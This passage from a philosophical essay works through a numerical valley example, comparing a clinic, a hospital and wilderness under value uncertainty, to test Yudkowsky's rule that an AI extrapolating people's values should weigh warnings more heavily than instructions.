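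0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (1 − d/20) = 1 − 0.03d

Waiting at p is better than settling on q now if she will have her answer within ten years. But if the hospital can still be built later at no extra cost, she could choose q today, so that people have a clinic in the meantime, and replace it with r if she turns out to be self B. With five years of reflection, this plan is worth 0.925, compared with 0.85 for waiting at p.

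These gains depend on her having something to learn. On the hidden-answer reading, she learns what really matters. On the chance reading, she learns who she will become, which is useful if she wants to respect her future values. On the indeterminacy reading, there is no fact to find, so the people who need a clinic would wait without any benefit from the delay.

### Instructions and warnings

Yudkowsky's cheesecake case illustrated the general rule that spread should weaken an extrapolated self's instructions much more than its warnings. He wanted an AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". He also required less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer toward one.

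Plain averaging has no such asymmetry built in. If cheesecake has an 80% chance of being worth *v*, making one adds 0.8*v* to the average and destroying one subtracts the same amount. An asymmetry appears only if one action takes more resources or is harder to undo.

In the valley example, the better choice can depend on whether the woman can undo it. Suppose k is 0.6, so that r is worth 0.6 and q is worth 0.54 if she can choose only once. In five years she will know which self is right, and the decision again covers 20 years. Choosing q now and adapting later is worth 0.765, of which 0.24 comes from self A and 0.525 from self B. If a hospital would destroy the wilderness for good, choosing r now is still worth only 0.6. Under averaging, she should therefore hold off, even though the self who objects to the hospital is the less likely one. But if she could remove the hospital and restore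 the wilderness completely, building first would be worth 0.78, and she should go ahead.

So averaging supports Yudkowsky's advice when an action is permanent and better information is on its way. He wanted something stronger, because he thought warnings deserved more weight even when they came from selves we can't understand. One way to add this weight is to double every expected loss, measured against how things are now. With k = 1, if the valley is wild and has no clinic, moving to r gives self B an expected gain of 0.6 and self A an expected loss of 0.4, which counts as 0.8. The woman would therefore refuse r, but she would accept q because neither self loses anything by it.

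If the hospital already exists and she could replace it with q, a modest clinic and a fully restored wilderness, the same rule gives the opposite result. Moving to q brings self A an expected gain of 0.4 and self B an expected loss of 0.3, which the rule doubles to 0.6, so the hospital stays. Plain averaging selects q in both cases. The extra weight on warnings protects whichever self got her way first. A patient who needs the hospital could reasonably say that leaving it unbuilt also deserves a warning.
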